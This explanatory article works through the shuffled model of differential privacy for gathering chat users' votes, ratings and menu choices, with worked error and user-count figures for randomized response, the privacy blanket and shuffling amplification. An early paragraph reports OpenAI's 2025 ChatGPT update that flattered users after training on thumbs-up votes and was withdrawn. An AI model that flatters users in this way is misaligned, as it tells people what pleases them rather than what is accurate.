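# Collecting user feedback for model training under the shuffled model of differential privacy: how many users are needed when each sends one anonymous message

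## What is the developer trying to learn, and who sees the answers?

The shuffled model of differential privacy lets a collector gather statistics from many people without learning any one person's answer. Each person's device randomly alters the answer before sending it, a separate service removes the senders' identities and shuffles the messages, and the collector sees only the shuffled messages. Differential privacy is the mathematical standard for measuring how much those messages, or any published statistic, can reveal about one person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as relatively mature and lists large technology companies and the US Census Bureau among its users.

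Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and 100,000 of its users are willing to judge its answers. The company can use their judgements to compare two versions of the assistant or to train it. OpenAI has done both. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI tests candidate versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users and looks at aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. For an update in April 2025, it also used the votes as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release because the model flattered users too much. It said user feedback had probably contributed, since such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Collecting the same votes privately would not have corrected this bias towards agreeable answers.

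For either purpose the company needs totals. The individual votes are a by-product, and a sensitive one, since a thumbs-down on a conversation about a divorce or a diagnosis tells the company something about the person who pressed it. Five kinds of feedback cover most of what a developer might ask for:

- **A yes-or-no vote**, such as thumbs up or thumbs down, or which of two answers was better. The developer wants to know how many said yes.
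- **A rating on a scale**, such as one to five stars, or a slider between 0 and 1. The developer wants the sum or the average.
- **One choice out of B**, such as the main reason for disliking an answer, picked from a menu of B reasons. The developer wants the number of users behind each reason, a task that researchers call frequency estimation.
- **A tick-all-that-apply list of B complaints.** A user may tick none of them or all of them. Often the developer only wants a complaint that nearly the most users share, and the name for that task is selection.
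- **A vector**, meaning a long list of numbers. The main example is a model update, the change to a model's parameters that a user's device computes from the user's own data. The developer wants the sum of all the vectors.

The kinds of feedback differ in how much one person can change the result. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues call this the sensitivity of a statistic in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the 2006 paper that most of the field builds on. The higher the sensitivity, the more random noise is needed to hide one person's answer. A user who changes a yes-or-no vote changes the number of yeses by one. A user who switches from one reason on a menu to another lowers one count by one and raises another by one, for a total change of two however long the menu is. A user who changes a list of ticks can change all B counts at once, and one who changes a vector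 can change the sum by as much as the limits on the vector's size allow.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Deleting names is not enough to keep users' answers private. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, recall that outsiders identified Netflix subscribers in a published set of anonymised viewing records by matching them against the Internet Movie Database. Publishing only totals can also reveal a person's answer. If a company releases the exact number of users with some complaint, and then the exact number among all users except Mr X, anyone can subtract one from the other to learn Mr X's answer.

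Differential privacy therefore puts a condition on the procedure that produces the output. Let M be a procedure that uses some randomness, let X and X′ be any two sets of answers that differ in one person's data, and let T be any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

Pr[M(X) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ T] + δ.

Changing one person's data can raise the probability of any observed outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small δ. The same limit applies in both directions because X and X′ can be swapped.

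At ε = 1 the factor is e, about 2.72. Suppose someone knows how every user except Ana voted, and thinks she was equally likely to have voted up or down. If δ = 0, no output can raise their confidence in either vote above 73%. If they had started out only 1% confident in one of the votes, that could rise to at most about 2.7%. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) gives ε = 0.1 as an example of a typical setting, which would limit a rise from 50% to 52.5%. The mathematics doesn't determine the right ε, and Dwork and colleagues treat it as a policy choice.

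The slack δ needs more care, because a value that looks tiny can give no useful protection. Suppose a procedure picks one of the n users at random and publishes that user's answer in full. Changing one person's data alters the output only when the procedure picks that person, which has probability 1/n. The procedure therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, although it exposes somebody every time. With 100,000 users, δ = 10⁻⁵ would permit this. A δ far below 1/n rules it out. At δ = 10⁻⁸, a procedure that published each person's answer with probability δ would expose, on average, one person per thousand surveys of this size. Vadhan interprets δ as an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as the whole dataset leaking.

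If the collected messages are private, any chart, average or model that the developer computes from them is at least as private, provided the developer doesn't go back to the users' data. But the guarantee covers only what the definition treats as one person's data. OpenDP's *The Local Model* illustrates this with taxi trips, where protecting a single trip is much weaker than protecting a passenger who took many. Similarly, if a chat user votes on fifty answers and each vote has its own guarantee at ε = 1, the basic rule for adding up guarantees gives that person only ε = 50, and a factor of e^50 offers no meaningful protection. The figures below assume one vote per user, so protecting the vote also protects the voter.

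Differential privacy, by design, still allows some inferences about individuals. If the totals show that most people who ask the assistant for tax advice are unhappy with it, anyone who knows that Ana asks for tax advice can guess that she is unhappy. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a leak, since the totals would have been much the same without her.

### Who sees what in the three models

The inequality does not settle who runs the procedure M, or who sees the answers before the noise goes in.

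In the **central model**, a trusted party sees the raw answers and publishes only noisy results. If the chat company is the trusted party, it sees every vote with a name attached, which is what the users wanted to avoid. If an outside body does the job, the company gets one noisy total, and the users must instead trust that body to be honest and to keep its servers secure. As NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* points out, the noise protects only the output, so a break-in at the server would expose the raw answers.

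In the **local model**, no such party exists. Each user randomises their answer before sending it, and the developer sees who sent what. The developer can look up the vote from Ana's account but cannot tell whether it is her real opinion or a result of the randomisation. Her privacy guarantee holds even if the developer and all the other users work together against her. Google, Apple and Microsoft have all collected user data this way.

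In the **shuffled model**, each user's device still randomises its own message, but an intermediary mixes all the messages and removes the senders' identities before the developer sees them. The model comes from Encode, Shuffle, Analyze, a design for monitoring software. Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues developed it after three years of running a local-model system in Google's Chrome browser, and described it in *Prochlo* (2017). *Amplification by Shuffling* (Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) and *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (Cheu, Smith and colleagues, 2019) independently gave the first formal analyses. Researchers are still refining the privacy calculations, as in *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy* (2026).

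A protocol in this model has three parts. The randomizer R is the program on the user's device that turns an answer x into a message. The shuffler S is the service that collects the messages and puts them in a uniformly random order. The analyzer A is the developer's program that reads the result and computes an estimate. With n users the whole protocol computes

A(S(R(x₁), …, R(xₙ))).

The privacy condition applies to the output of the shuffler S. Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee, so the analyzer can be any program, run by somebody the users do not trust. Without S, this becomes the local model, in which the randomizer R has to satisfy the condition on its own. The shuffler that Bittau and colleagues built mixes messages and also holds them back until enough similar ones have arrived, using a randomised threshold. The formal model assumes only that the shuffler puts messages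 in random order, and that it does this perfectly.

When each vote is yes or no, the shuffled messages are ones and zeros in random order, so the developer learns only the number of ones. Users must still randomise their votes, because anyone who knew the exact count and the other 99,999 votes could work out the last one by subtraction. Shuffling alone therefore gives no differential privacy, but it lets each user add much less randomness than the local model requires.

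### What counts as one message

Much of the theory depends on how many messages each user may send. Cheu and colleagues let the randomizer produce m messages per user, each of which enters the shuffler separately. A single-message protocol has m = 1. The message can be any length, so it may be one bit, a whole list of ticks, or a vector with a million entries.

The two ways of counting can give very different results when the task is adding up ratings. In the protocol of Cheu and colleagues, each user sends a number of one-bit messages proportional to ε√n, which is roughly 300 for 100,000 users at ε = 1, ignoring constant factors. In *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model* (Balle, Bell and colleagues, 2019), each user sends one message whose length grows with log n, so perhaps a couple of dozen bits. This requires far less data from each user, but the estimate is less accurate.

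Answers sent in one message stay together. If Ana ticks "too slow" and "wrong dates" and sends both ticks in one message, the developer learns that some user has both complaints. If she sends them as two messages, the shuffler mixes them with everybody else's and nothing links them. A long list of ticks can be distinctive enough to identify a user, so a single-message randomizer has to disguise the combination as well as the individual ticks.

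### Randomised response

The simplest randomizer, randomized response, is older than differential privacy. Warner proposed it in the 1960s for surveys on embarrassing subjects, so that no single answer would prove anything about the respondent. In the version given in *Differential Privacy in the Shuffle Model* (Cheu, 2022), the user's device sends the result of a fair coin flip with probability p and the user's real vote with probability 1 − p. The coin flip matches the real vote half the time, so the message is true with probability 1 − p/2.

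For the local model at privacy level ε, p has to be 2/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1, p is about 0.54, and the message is true with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. Ana is then e times as likely to send a thumbs-up if she liked the answer as if she did not (73% against 27%), which is the largest ratio the definition allows with δ = 0. The earlier limit of 73% on an even guess comes from this ratio.

The raw count of yes messages is biased, but the developer knows p and can correct for it. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 users liked the answer. On average, about 43,900 of them send a yes, as do about 10,800 of the 40,000 who disliked it, for a total of roughly 54,600. The analyzer subtracts np/2 (about 26,900), the number of yeses that coin flips alone would produce, and divides the remainder by 1 − p (about 0.46) to recover the 60,000.

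On any real occasion the coin flips do not come out exactly average. Each message has a variance of 0.73 × 0.27, about 0.197, whichever way the user voted. Over 100,000 independent messages this adds up to a standard deviation of about 140 in the raw count. The analyzer's division by 0.46 then magnifies the noise along with the signal, and the estimated count ends up with a standard deviation of about 303. For general n and ε the figure is

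√(n · e^ε) / (e^ε − 1),

or roughly √n/ε when ε is small.

A trusted party in the central model can do far better with the Laplace mechanism, which Dwork and colleagues introduced. The party counts the true votes and adds one random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from the peak. Changing one vote shifts the true count by at most one, so it changes the likelihood of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1, regardless of the number of users.

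So with the same privacy guarantee, the error is 303 in the local model and 1.4 in the central model. Noise is added once to the central count, while the local count includes separate noise from each of 100,000 users. That noise partly cancels, but what remains grows with √n. Cheu's survey cites proofs by two groups that every local protocol for counting votes has an error of at least the order of √n/ε, so a better randomizer could improve on randomized response by at most a constant factor.

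Bittau and colleagues had this problem with their Chrome system, which processed up to billions of randomised reports a day. They found the noise was about ten times worse than the theoretical best case, and estimated that an analysis of a billion reports could miss a signal present in up to a million of them.

### Users needed, and two kinds of error

An error of 303 votes out of 100,000 is only 0.3 percentage points, which a developer may not mind. It is more useful to ask how many users the developer needs for a good enough answer. This number, called the sample complexity in the research literature, is the smallest number of users for which a protocol reaches a stated accuracy at a stated privacy level. More users help even in the local model, because the noise in the count grows with √n while the count itself grows with n. The error in the share therefore shrinks like 1/√n, compared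 with 1/n in the central model.

So far all of the error has been privacy error, the part that comes from the added randomness. If the company cares only about these 100,000 people, there is no other kind. Usually it wants to know what its whole user base thinks, and then the respondents are a sample, and a different 100,000 would have voted a little differently. This is sampling error. For a random sample of 100,000 and a true approval rate of 50%, where it is largest, the standard deviation of the count is √(100,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), about 158. It would be there if nobody had added any noise. (Users who bother to press a thumb may also differ from those who don't, and neither figure covers that.)

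The two errors are independent, so their squares add. In the local model, a privacy error of 303 and a sampling error of 158 combine to about 342, most of it from privacy. In the central model, the privacy error is only 1.4, so the total is about 158. Even at ε = 0.1, where the Laplace noise is ten times larger, the total only rises from 158.1 to 158.7.

Which errors count makes a large difference to the number of users needed. Suppose the company wants the approval rate with a standard deviation of one percentage point, at ε = 1 and a true rate of 50%:

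| | Users needed, privacy error only | Users needed, both errors |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | – | 2,500 |
| Central model | 142 | 2,508 |
| Local model | 9,207 | 11,707 |

The local model needs 65 times as many users as the central model according to the left-hand column, but fewer than five times as many according to the right-hand column. Theoretical papers often report the privacy error alone, which is the right way to compare protocols but can exaggerate what a developer would gain by switching. Once the privacy error is well below the sampling error, a better protocol reduces the number of users needed by almost nothing.

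Randomised response can be too noisy to measure rare answers. If one user in a thousand has a certain complaint, about 100 of the 100,000 respondents have it, and the sampling error in that count is only about 10. The Laplace noise of 1.4 is still negligible by comparison. A yes-or-no question about that complaint using randomised response still has an error of 303, three times the count the developer is trying to measure. Apple had a similar problem when it used the local model to estimate the popularity of different emojis. According to NIST, the results were useful only for the most popular ones.

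## How can one anonymous yes-or-no message per user be enough?

In the local model at ε = 1, about 54,000 of the 100,000 users send a coin flip instead of their real vote. Every device needs this much randomness because the developer can see who sent which message, so only Ana's own coin protects her. Once a shuffler has removed the names, other people's coin flips protect her too. Cheu and colleagues proved that the total number of coin flips a large crowd then needs does not grow with the number of users. At ε = 1 their formula gives about a thousand, and a sharper calculation gives fewer than a hundred.

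### The one-bit protocol

The protocol is randomised response with a much smaller chance of a coin flip. Let λ be the average number of coin flips among the n users.

1. Each user's device sends a fair coin flip, 1 or 0, with probability λ/n. Otherwise it sends the true vote, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The devices choose independently, and nobody else learns which of the two a device sent.
2. The shuffler puts the n bits in random order and passes them to the developer.
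3. The developer adds up the bits and subtracts λ/2, the number of ones that the coin flips produce on average. Multiplying the remainder by n/(n − λ) then makes up for the votes that coin flips replaced.

The estimate is right on average. The shuffled pile of messages reveals only the number of ones, because anyone who knew that number could produce an equally random pile by writing down that many ones, adding zeros for the remaining messages and shuffling. So if that number is private, so is the whole pile, and Cheu and colleagues only had to analyse the number of ones.

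Suppose an attacker knows every vote except Ana's and knows which users sent coin flips. If Ana sent a coin flip, her message contains no information about her vote. If she sent her true vote, the attacker can subtract all the other true votes from the total, which leaves the sum of the coin flips plus Ana's vote.

Suppose there were 400 coin flips, and 210 of the remaining 401 bits are ones. If Ana voted yes, 209 of the coins came up 1, and if she voted no, 210 did. Getting 209 ones is 210/191, or about 1.10, times as likely as getting 210, which would move an even guess about Ana's vote to a 52% chance of yes. This ratio is the number of remaining ones divided by the number of remaining zeros. Privacy at level ε fails only when the ratio is above e^ε or below e^−ε.

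That requires a very lopsided set of coin flips. With s coins and a small ε, the number of ones has to stray from s/2 by about εs/4. A standard inequality (Hoeffding's) puts the probability of this at no more than 2·exp(−ε²s/8). Setting that equal to δ gives

s = 8 · log(2/δ) / ε²,

where log is the natural logarithm. The number of users does not appear. This is only a sketch of the argument. The full proof also has to allow for the number of coin flips being random, and Cheu and colleagues end up with λ = 64·log(4/δ)/ε², which is 973 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

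The accuracy depends on λ. Half of the coin flips agree with the vote they replace, so about λ/2 of the messages are false, and the error in the count has a standard deviation of about √(λ/2). Cheu and colleagues therefore get an error of order √log(1/δ)/ε, compared with √n/ε in the local model and 1/ε in the central model. The one-bit protocol's error is larger than the central model's by a factor of √log(1/δ), which is about 3.7 at δ = 10⁻⁶, plus a constant.

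### The privacy blanket

Balle and colleagues generalised the protocol to a question with k possible answers. With probability γ, a device ignores its user and sends one of the k answers chosen uniformly at random. Otherwise it sends the truth. The random answers form what they call the privacy blanket, because a true answer hides among them. Balle and colleagues proved that for ε up to 1 the shuffled messages are (ε, δ)-differentially private if

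γ = max{ 14k · log(2/δ) / ((n − 1)ε²), 27k / ((n − 1)ε) },

provided this comes to less than 1. The second term is there for the proof. It exceeds the first only when δ is above about 0.29 (or even higher for ε below 1), and nobody would use such a δ.

The proof is similar to the argument about Ana's vote. When messages have k possible values, shuffling them reveals only how often each value occurs. The attacker again removes every true answer except Ana's, which leaves the random answers plus hers. To decide whether she gave answer 1 or answer 2, the attacker can ignore the counts of the other answers, since they are equally likely either way. The only evidence is the ratio N₁/N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of remaining messages with answers 1 and 2.

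If Ana gave answer 1, then N₂ is a binomial count with n − 1 trials and success probability γ/k, and N₁ is a count with the same distribution plus one for Ana's own message. Ignoring her message, both counts have the same average, c. The ratio N₁/N₂ can reach e^ε only if N₁ is at least c·e^(ε/2) or N₂ is at most c·e^(−ε/2). A Chernoff bound, which limits how far a binomial count strays from its average, shows that each of these events has probability below δ/2 once c reaches 14·log(2/δ)/ε². The formula has a factor of k because each of the k possible answers needs an average of c random messages.

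A blanket exists for other randomizers too, including ones that never explicitly choose between truth and noise. Each possible message has a minimum probability of being sent, taken across all the answers a user could have, and γ is the sum of these minimums. The device behaves as if, with probability γ, it sends a message that doesn't depend on the user's data. Balle and colleagues showed that no larger γ would work. For example, when the device adds Laplace noise to a number between 0 and 1 at local privacy level ε₀, γ is e^(−ε₀/2).

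### 100,000 users, and 1,000

For the yes-or-no vote of 100,000 chat users, k is 2. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives γ = 0.41%, so on average 406 users send a random answer and 99,594 send the truth. About half of the random answers, 203, are false. If 60,000 users liked the answer, the shuffled messages contain 59,959 ones on average. The developer subtracts 203 and multiplies by 1.0041 to get an estimate that averages 60,000, with a standard deviation of about 14.

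The privacy error of 14 is small next to the sampling error of 158. Together they come to 158.8, compared with 158.1 without privacy protection and 342 in the local model. A stricter δ adds little error because the number of random answers depends on δ only through a logarithm. At δ = 10⁻⁸, that number rises from 406 to 535 and the privacy error from 14 to 16. With an error of 14, the shuffled model can also measure a complaint that only 100 of the 100,000 users share, which the local model could not do.

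With 1,000 users, about 406 answers must still be random, or 41% of the total. The privacy error is 21 users, or 2.1 percentage points, which is more than the sampling error of 16 users. Randomised response in the local model would have an error of 30 users, so shuffling helps rather little. At this size, the formulas of Cheu and colleagues require about 61% of answers to be random, which is more than the local model needs without a shuffler.

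These formulas are pessimistic, however. With 406 coin flips, the ratio of ones to zeros passes e only if the 407 remaining bits split about 298 to 109, which is more than nine standard deviations from an even split and far rarer than one in a million. Balle and colleagues also derived a sharper bound that has no neat formula but can be evaluated by computer. Under this bound, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, about 85 random answers are enough for 100,000 users, and with 1,000 users about 7% need to answer at random instead of 41%.

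| ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Random answers, 1,000 users | Error, 1,000 users | Random answers, 100,000 users | Error, 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model (δ = 0) | 54% | 30 | 54% | 303 |
| Shuffled model, formula for γ | 41% | 21 | 0.41% | 14 |
| Shuffled model, numerical bound | 7% | 6.4 | 0.085% | 6.5 |
| Central model (δ = 0) | none | 1.4 | none | 1.4 |
| Sampling error alone | – | 16 | – | 158 |

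To estimate an approval rate near 50% to within one percentage point, counting both errors as before, the shuffled model needs about 3,260 users if the developer sets γ by the formula, and roughly 2,700 with the numerical bound. The local model needed 11,707 and the central model 2,508. The developer can get from 3,260 to 2,700 by replacing a loose calculation with a tighter one, without changing the protocol.

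The probability of a coin flip depends on n, so the developer must estimate n before the devices answer. Suppose the developer sets that probability at 0.41%, expecting 100,000 replies, and only 1,000 arrive. The pile then contains about four random answers, which barely hide Ana's. Cheu and colleagues point out that n can stand for a lower limit on the number of honest users, since extra messages don't harm privacy if they are independent of the honest users' data. A cautious developer would therefore choose the probability for the smallest number of honest users who might reply, and accept a few more coin flips than necessary if more do.

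### Amplification by shuffling

A device that sends a coin flip 0.41% of the time gives its user very little protection by itself. A user who liked the answer is about 490 times as likely to send a yes as one who did not, which corresponds to a local guarantee of ε₀ = 6.2. After shuffling, the guarantee is ε = 1 and the factor is at most 2.72, apart from the slack δ. This strengthening is called amplification by shuffling. (In the other direction, a single-message protocol that is private after shuffling always has at least a weak local guarantee.)

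Amplification is not special to yes-or-no votes. Erlingsson and colleagues had shown that shuffling the messages of any randomizer with a local guarantee ε₀ below 1/2 gives

ε = 12ε₀ · √(log(1/δ)/n)

for at least 1,000 users. With 100,000 users and δ = 10⁻⁶, an ε₀ of just under 0.5 becomes about 0.07. A developer who only wants ε = 1 would rather have less noise on each device, which means a larger ε₀, and this result does not extend that far. When Cheu and colleagues tried to stretch its proof to larger ε₀ for randomised response, the best error they could get at ε = 1 grew like n^(5/12), hardly better than the local model's √n.

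Balle and colleagues closed much of this gap. Their theorem says that if every device uses a randomizer with local guarantee ε₀, the shuffled messages are (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε of order min(ε₀, 1) · e^ε₀ · √(log(1/δ)/n),

as long as ε₀ is at most half of log(n/log(1/δ)). The blanket explains why this works for any randomizer. A local guarantee of ε₀ means that no message is more than e^ε₀ times as likely under one answer as under another, so γ is at least e^(−ε₀). A crowd of n users therefore produces at least n·e^(−ε₀) messages, on average, that have nothing to do with anyone's data.

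A developer can use amplification in two ways. One is to put a shuffler behind an existing local system and leave the system unchanged. The totals are as noisy as before, but ε falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of users. The other is to fix ε and have each device add less noise as the number of users grows, as the one-bit protocol does.

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn in nearly the worst case. In *Mutual Information Bounds in the Shuffle Model*, Su, Cheng and Wang (2025) instead studied how much the shuffled messages reveal on average. They found that an attacker who knows everyone else's answers learns at most about (e^ε₀ − 1)/(2n) nats about one user's answer, plus terms that shrink faster as n grows (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For the 100,000 users with ε₀ = 6.2, the main term is about 0.0035 bits, while a yes-or-no vote contains at most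 one bit. A low average doesn't rule out rare cases in which the messages reveal much more, so this bound complements the (ε, δ) guarantee but cannot replace it.

### Tighter bounds and fewer users

For a fixed target ε, Balle and colleagues' theorem implies that the number of users needed grows like e^(2ε₀). In *Hiding Among the Clones*, Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020) reduced this to e^ε₀ by replacing the theorem's factor of e^ε₀ with e^(ε₀/2) for ε₀ above 1. They also showed that no better dependence on ε₀ is possible. Cheu and colleagues already had this rate for yes-or-no votes, and the newer result extends it to every randomizer with a local guarantee.

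In the proof by Feldman and colleagues, Ana's message is hidden among messages that look as if she had sent them, rather than among messages that are independent of everyone's data. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether her answer was x or x′. Because of the local guarantee, any other user's message behaves, with probability e^(−ε₀)/2, exactly like a message from someone with answer x, and with the same probability like one from someone with answer x′. Feldman and colleagues call these messages clones. On average there are n·e^(−ε₀) clones, each equally likely to match either answer. The attacker has to detect the one message Ana adds to one of the two groups, which is again the problem of finding one extra bit among coin flips.

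For a randomizer with ε₀ = 5.7, guaranteeing ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶ takes about 5 million users under the general theorem of Balle and colleagues, but 100,000 under the formula of Feldman and colleagues. This improvement matters most for randomizers that nobody has analysed individually. For the yes-or-no vote, 100,000 users at ε₀ = 5.7 give about 670 random answers, more than the 406 that Balle and colleagues' own formula for randomised response requires. Feldman and colleagues' formula applies only if the crowd supplies at least 16·log(2/δ) clones on average, or 232 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Their numerical tests suggest that with too few clones there is no amplification at all.

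A single number ε₀ still describes a randomizer rather crudely, since two randomizers with the same ε₀ can hide a message in a crowd to very different degrees. *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy* replaces ε₀ with a number called the shuffle index, χ = √γ/σ. Here γ is the size of the blanket, and σ measures how easily an attacker could tell two answers apart against that blanket, for the pair of answers that is easiest to separate. When δ is a fixed fraction of 1/n and n is large,

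ε ≈ (1/χ) · √(log n / n).

Doubling χ therefore halves ε for the same number of users, or cuts the number of users needed for the same ε to roughly a quarter. The paper gives upper and lower bounds on ε. For randomised response with three or more possible answers, the bounds converge as n grows, so later proofs can tighten them only by a vanishing amount. For yes-or-no votes, they differ by at most a factor of about √2.

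Suppose the 100,000 users keep the local model's randomizer with ε₀ = 1 and the developer adds a shuffler. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula of Feldman and colleagues guarantees ε = 0.073. The true value is between about 0.010 and 0.013 according to the shuffle index. To certify 0.013 with Feldman and colleagues' formula, the developer would need more than 3 million users. Much of this difference comes from rounding in the formula. Feldman and colleagues also published a program that computes a tighter value directly from the clone counts.

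The approximation behind the shuffle index holds only for strong privacy, with ε around 0.01 for a crowd of this size, so it does not apply to the example at ε = 1. In that range, limiting each user to a single message loses almost no accuracy. *Shuffling-Aware Optimization for Private Vector Mean Estimation* (Takagi and Liew, 2026) proves that the best unbiased single-message protocol for estimating an average has nearly the same error as the central model's Gaussian mechanism, in which a trusted party adds bell-shaped noise to the true average. The remaining difference shrinks towards zero as the privacy requirement gets stricter.

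## How many users do ratings and multiple-choice answers need?

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula for γ requires about 203 random answers for each possible message, however many users take part. A yes-or-no vote has two possible messages, which gives the earlier figure of 406. A menu of ten reasons needs about 2,030. A slider between 0 and 1 has no fixed number of possible answers, so the developer has to choose how many to allow, and the best choice depends on the number of users.

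### Scores anywhere between 0 and 1

*Differentially Private Aggregation in the Shuffle Model* (2021) describes adding real numbers as a basic building block of many machine-learning tasks. Balle and colleagues do this with one message per user. The developer first chooses a whole number k, which sets how finely the devices report their numbers.

1. The device multiplies the score by k and rounds the result up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average right. With k = 8, a score of 0.7 becomes 5.6, which the device rounds to 6 with probability 60% and to 5 with probability 40%.
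2. With probability γ, the device throws this number away and sends a random whole number from 0 to k. Otherwise it sends the rounded score.
3. The developer adds up the shuffled numbers, divides by k, and corrects for the random answers in the same way as for votes.

The rounding has to be random. If 100,000 users all chose 0.7 and their devices rounded to the nearest level, every device would send 6, and the developer would compute an average of 0.75. Random rounding makes individual messages noisier, but the noise mostly cancels out in the sum.

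Let c stand for the 203 random answers per level. A message can take k + 1 values, so about c(k + 1) users send a random number. Each of them adds at most 1/2 to the squared error of the sum. Rounding adds at most 1/(4k²) for each user, since the variance is largest when a score falls halfway between two levels. The squared error of the sum is therefore at most about

n/(4k²) + c(k + 1)/2,

apart from a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² for the final correction, which is close to 1 in a large crowd. A finer scale shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest at k = (n/c)^(1/3), where both terms are of order c^(2/3)·n^(1/3). The squared error grows like n^(1/3), so the error itself grows like n^(1/6).

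For 100,000 users, (n/c)^(1/3) is 7.9, so the best scale has k = 8 and nine levels. The error bound is then about 37, on a sum between 0 and 100,000. With k = 1, each device would turn the score into a yes-or-no vote, and the bound would be 159, nearly all of it from rounding. With k = 100, rounding would hardly matter, but a fifth of the users would have to send random numbers, and the bound would be 127.

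At fixed ε and δ, the squared error of a sum of scores has to grow like n^(1/3) with the number of users n, while the squared error of a yes-or-no count can stay constant (Shvets, 2026, *Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy*). Balle and colleagues proved that no single-message protocol can improve on the n^(1/3) rate for sums.

Takagi and Liew's result that one message can nearly match the central model is compatible with this because it applies to stronger privacy, meaning smaller ε. Balle and colleagues' protocol has error proportional to 1/ε^(2/3), while the central model's error is proportional to 1/ε. The ratio between them grows like (ε√n)^(1/3), ignoring the part that depends on δ. For 100,000 users, this factor is about 6.8 at ε = 1 but only about 1.5 at ε = 0.01. Takagi and Liew let ε shrink almost as fast as 1/√n, so the ratio stays small in their setting.

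### Users needed for an average

Dividing the sum by n turns an error of order n^(1/6) into an error of order n^(−5/6) in the average score. To reduce that error to α, the developer needs on the order of α^(−6/5) users, compared with 1/α in the central model and 1/α² in the local model. Each extra decimal place of accuracy therefore requires 10 times as many users in the central model, about 16 times as many with one shuffled message per user, and 100 times as many in the local model.

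At α = 0.001, these rates come to 1,000 users for the central model, 4,000 for the shuffled model and a million for the local model. But the rates leave out constants. Using the full formulas at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, we calculated that the central model needs about 1,400 users and the single-message shuffled protocol about 32,000, which is eight times as many as its rate suggests. A simple local protocol, in which each device randomly rounds the score to 0 or 1 and then applies randomised response, needs about 1.1 million.

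Part of that factor comes from the loose formula for γ. For votes, Balle and colleagues' numerical bound cut the number of random answers per possible message from 203 to about 43. The same reduction per level would cut the slider's error by a factor of about 1.7, because the error is proportional to c^(1/3).

All of these figures leave out sampling error. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a developer needs 83,000 respondents to estimate the average across all users to within 0.001, even without privacy protection. The single-message protocol raises this to about 97,000. Recruiting the extra 14,000 users is a real burden, but the increase is much smaller than the gap between 1,400 and 32,000 would suggest.

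Privacy error is larger relative to sampling error when users agree with one another, because the devices add the same amount of randomness whether or not opinions differ. If nearly everyone puts the slider close to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the sampling error in the sum of 100,000 scores is only about 16, and the privacy error could be more than twice that.

### Five stars

A five-star rating can use the same formula with k = 4. The stars are five evenly spaced levels, so the devices have nothing to round and the first term of the error disappears. The second term, c(k + 1)/2, doesn't depend on n because k is fixed at 4. As with votes, the error in the sum therefore doesn't grow with the number of users.

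With 100,000 users, as before, about 1,016 (1%) send a random number of stars. If the true ratings are evenly spread from one to five, the total is about 300,000 stars and its privacy error is about 64. The privacy error is largest, at 79 stars, when everybody gives one star or everybody gives five. The sampling error for evenly spread ratings is 447 stars. The two errors combine to about 452 stars, so privacy adds roughly 1% to the sampling error. In the local model, the privacy error would be about 1,300 stars.

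With 10 million users, there would still be about 1,016 random ratings and the privacy error would still be around 64 stars. The bound on the slider's error would double from 37 to 75, with each user's rating measured on a scale of 0 to 1. A developer who can choose the form's design can avoid this growth by offering stars instead of a slider. Users who would have chosen a value between two stars then have to round it themselves, and their rounding may be biased.

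The shuffled star ratings also show how many users gave each rating, which an average conceals. A developer may want the same for a slider, for instance to see whether users are split into two camps. The developer could divide the scale into bins and count the users in each, but this treats neighbouring bins as unrelated options. *Robust Single-message Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocol for Accurate Distribution Estimation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the order of the values. Its randomizer has two adjustable settings, chosen to preserve as much information about the true value as possible. The developer's program then searches for the distribution that best explains the messages, smoothing the estimates for neighbouring values during the search.

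Li and colleagues tested this protocol on one synthetic and three real datasets. At ε = 0.01 it had roughly half the error of competing protocols, and on jagged distributions it did about ten times better. Some of the competing protocols send several messages per user, so a well-chosen single-message protocol can be more accurate than a less suitable one that sends more.

### One reason from a menu of B

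For a menu of B reasons, the developer wants a count for each reason. The obvious method is the randomised response used for votes, with B possible answers instead of two. The developer subtracts the expected number of random answers, about 203, from each reason's count and scales up the rest.

Suppose a share f of the users chose some reason. Its count is uncertain because of the roughly 203 random answers that land on it, and also because some of the users who chose it sent something random. About 203·B devices send random answers in total, and a share f of those belong to this reason's supporters. The variance of the count is therefore roughly

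203 · (1 + f·B).

For a reason that hardly anybody chose, the error is about √203, or 14, however long the menu is. If everybody chose the same reason, its error is about √(203·B), which is the source of the worst-case error of order √B. This larger error falls on popular answers, where it matters least relative to the count.

Long menus need a different encoding, such as the one Google used in RAPPOR, its system for collecting statistics from Chrome. The device writes a list of B bits, with a 1 for the reason the user chose and 0 everywhere else. It then flips each bit independently with a small probability p and sends the whole list as one message. To estimate the count for a reason, the developer adds up the bits in that position, then corrects for the flips by subtracting np and dividing by 1 − 2p.

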